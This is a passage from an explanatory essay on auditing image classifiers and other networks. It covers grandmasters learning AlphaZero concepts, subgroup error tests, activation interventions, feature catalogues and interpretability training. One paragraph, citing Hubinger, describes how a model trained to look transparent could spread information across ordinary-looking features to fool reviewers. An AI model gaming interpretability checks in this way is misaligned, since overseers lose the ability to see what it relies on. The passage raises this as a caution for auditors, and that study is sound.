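| 1 | 0% | 42% | 42 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 25 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 16 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6 |

All four players improved, but the tests were small. The scores are consistent with 12 puzzles per test for three players and 16 for the fourth, so the players gained five, three, two and one correct answers. Their combined score rose from 13 out of 52 to 24.

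One successful concept was to improve one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's, often by switching between the two sides of the board. The player who studied it solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards. Another concept was to put space ahead of material. One player found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but rejected its move in a later one because the opponent could then try to keep the extra material. Schut and colleagues concluded that this player had not learned the concept. They also noticed that players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in the final test but chose a more familiar one.

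The study supports Olah's hope that people can learn unfamiliar concepts with effort. It also partly answers Filan, since the researchers used the network's activations to decide what to teach. But they compared each grandmaster only with that player's own earlier score. The student networks had a comparison group trained on random positions. A similar group of grandmasters would have shown whether studying any set of AlphaZero's moves helps just as much. The researchers acknowledge that the puzzles may also have varied in difficulty.

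The task was also easier than an audit. The filters selected concepts that a network could learn from a few examples, and the students were among the best players in the world. They could see from AlphaZero's calculations what each idea would lead to, but an image classifier has no comparable line of reasoning to examine. Most importantly, the grandmasters were learning to imitate a system when it was right, whereas an auditor has to predict when a system will be wrong. An auditor could learn to recognise new examples of a feature without foreseeing the harm it might cause.

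### Tests that need no names

An auditor may not need to understand a model's features. A subgroup test compares the model's error rates for different kinds of patient, whatever features it uses. If a classifier is right for 97% of the patients in a group that makes up 90% of the test set, and for 77% of the rest, its overall accuracy is 95%, and the lower accuracy for the smaller group shows up only when the two groups are reported separately.

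Tests that compare a model's performance across patient groups have already found faults that nobody had traced to a feature. Gichoya and colleagues describe a study by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, which found that chest X-ray models were more likely to wrongly identify Black and female patients as healthy than White and male ones. Because Gichoya and colleagues could not isolate the cue that models use to identify race, they recommend that developers report performance by race, sex and age, and that datasets include patients' self-reported race where possible.

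An auditor can combine subgroup tests with interventions. Suppose $d_k$ is a learned direction that nobody can interpret and $a_k$ is its strength in an image. Subtracting $a_k d_k$ from the activations $h$ removes its contribution, and the effect on group $g$ is

$$\Delta_g=\text{error}_g(h-a_k d_k)-\text{error}_g(h)$$

If removing the direction raises the error rate by 1 percentage point at one hospital and 15 at another, the classifier depends on it far more at the second hospital. The auditor can learn this without being able to describe the feature. Schut and colleagues ran a related check on concepts that already had names and found that strengthening a concept's direction inside AlphaZero could help it solve more puzzles on that theme.

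Neither method covers everything. Subgroup tests work only for recorded groups with enough people in them. Gichoya and colleagues had to exclude Native American patients because there were too few. Combining attributes quickly makes the groups smaller. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 groups, so a test set of 5,000 patients would average about five per group. Subgroup tests would also miss a shortcut that helps equally in every recorded group.

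Interventions can miss redundant features, as the X-ray grid showed, and they measure effects only on the images in the test. An auditor also can't learn from them whether the classifier ought to depend on a feature. A large effect at one hospital could come from a local style of laterality marker or from a disease that is more common there. To tell which, someone would still have to find out what the feature responds to.

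### Shared catalogues and human-like features

Naming features would take much less work if different networks learned the same ones, because reviewers could match a new model against an existing catalogue and spend their time on the features missing from it. Olah and colleagues imagined a "periodic table of visual features" that would hold across models. They wrote that if features mostly differ between networks, researchers would have to concentrate on a few socially important models and hope that these stop changing every year.

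The evidence for shared features is strongest in the early layers, where a dangerous shortcut is least likely to be recognisable. A catalogue of shared features would probably include edges, curves and high-low frequency detectors, but would be less likely to include a detector for one hospital's laterality markers, which exists only because of how a particular dataset was assembled. The features missing from the catalogue would be few but unusually important, and reviewers would have no earlier work to help interpret them. Even a perfect match establishes only what a feature responds to, and whether that is a problem depends on the network's task. For example, a finger detector may be harmless in a network that recognises gestures but a fault in one that identifies fish.

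Another approach is to train models so that their features are easier for people to understand. Colin and colleagues found that models were easier to interpret if they had small, well-defined areas of activation and if they matched people's judgements of broad similarity, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or more like grass. The correlation between this match and people's ability to locate features was 0.84 on one dataset of judgements and 0.71 on another, where it was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest training models to respond locally and to reproduce people's choices of the odd one out among several objects.

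These are correlations across six models, so they don't show that changing either property would make a given model easier to understand. DINOv3, which was trained for local features, is encouraging, but it may differ from DINOv2 in other ways. Colin and colleagues say researchers still need to test directly whether such training reduces a model's performance.

Training a model to be interpretable could make measurements of its interpretability unreliable. Hubinger warns that rewarding a model for looking transparent may produce one that only looks transparent. For example, if training penalised a classifier for every feature that reviewers found strange, the classifier could learn to spread the same information over many features that each looked ordinary. Reviewers would then rate it as more interpretable, even though it still used that information.

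Colin and colleagues caution that a model with more interpretable features may still fail when conditions change, and that interpretability alone is not evidence of safety. In the COVID-19 classifiers, for example, a feature that detects a laterality marker would probably score well for interpretability, because the marker is small, sharply defined and familiar to every radiologist. A classifier that relied on that feature would still fail at another hospital.
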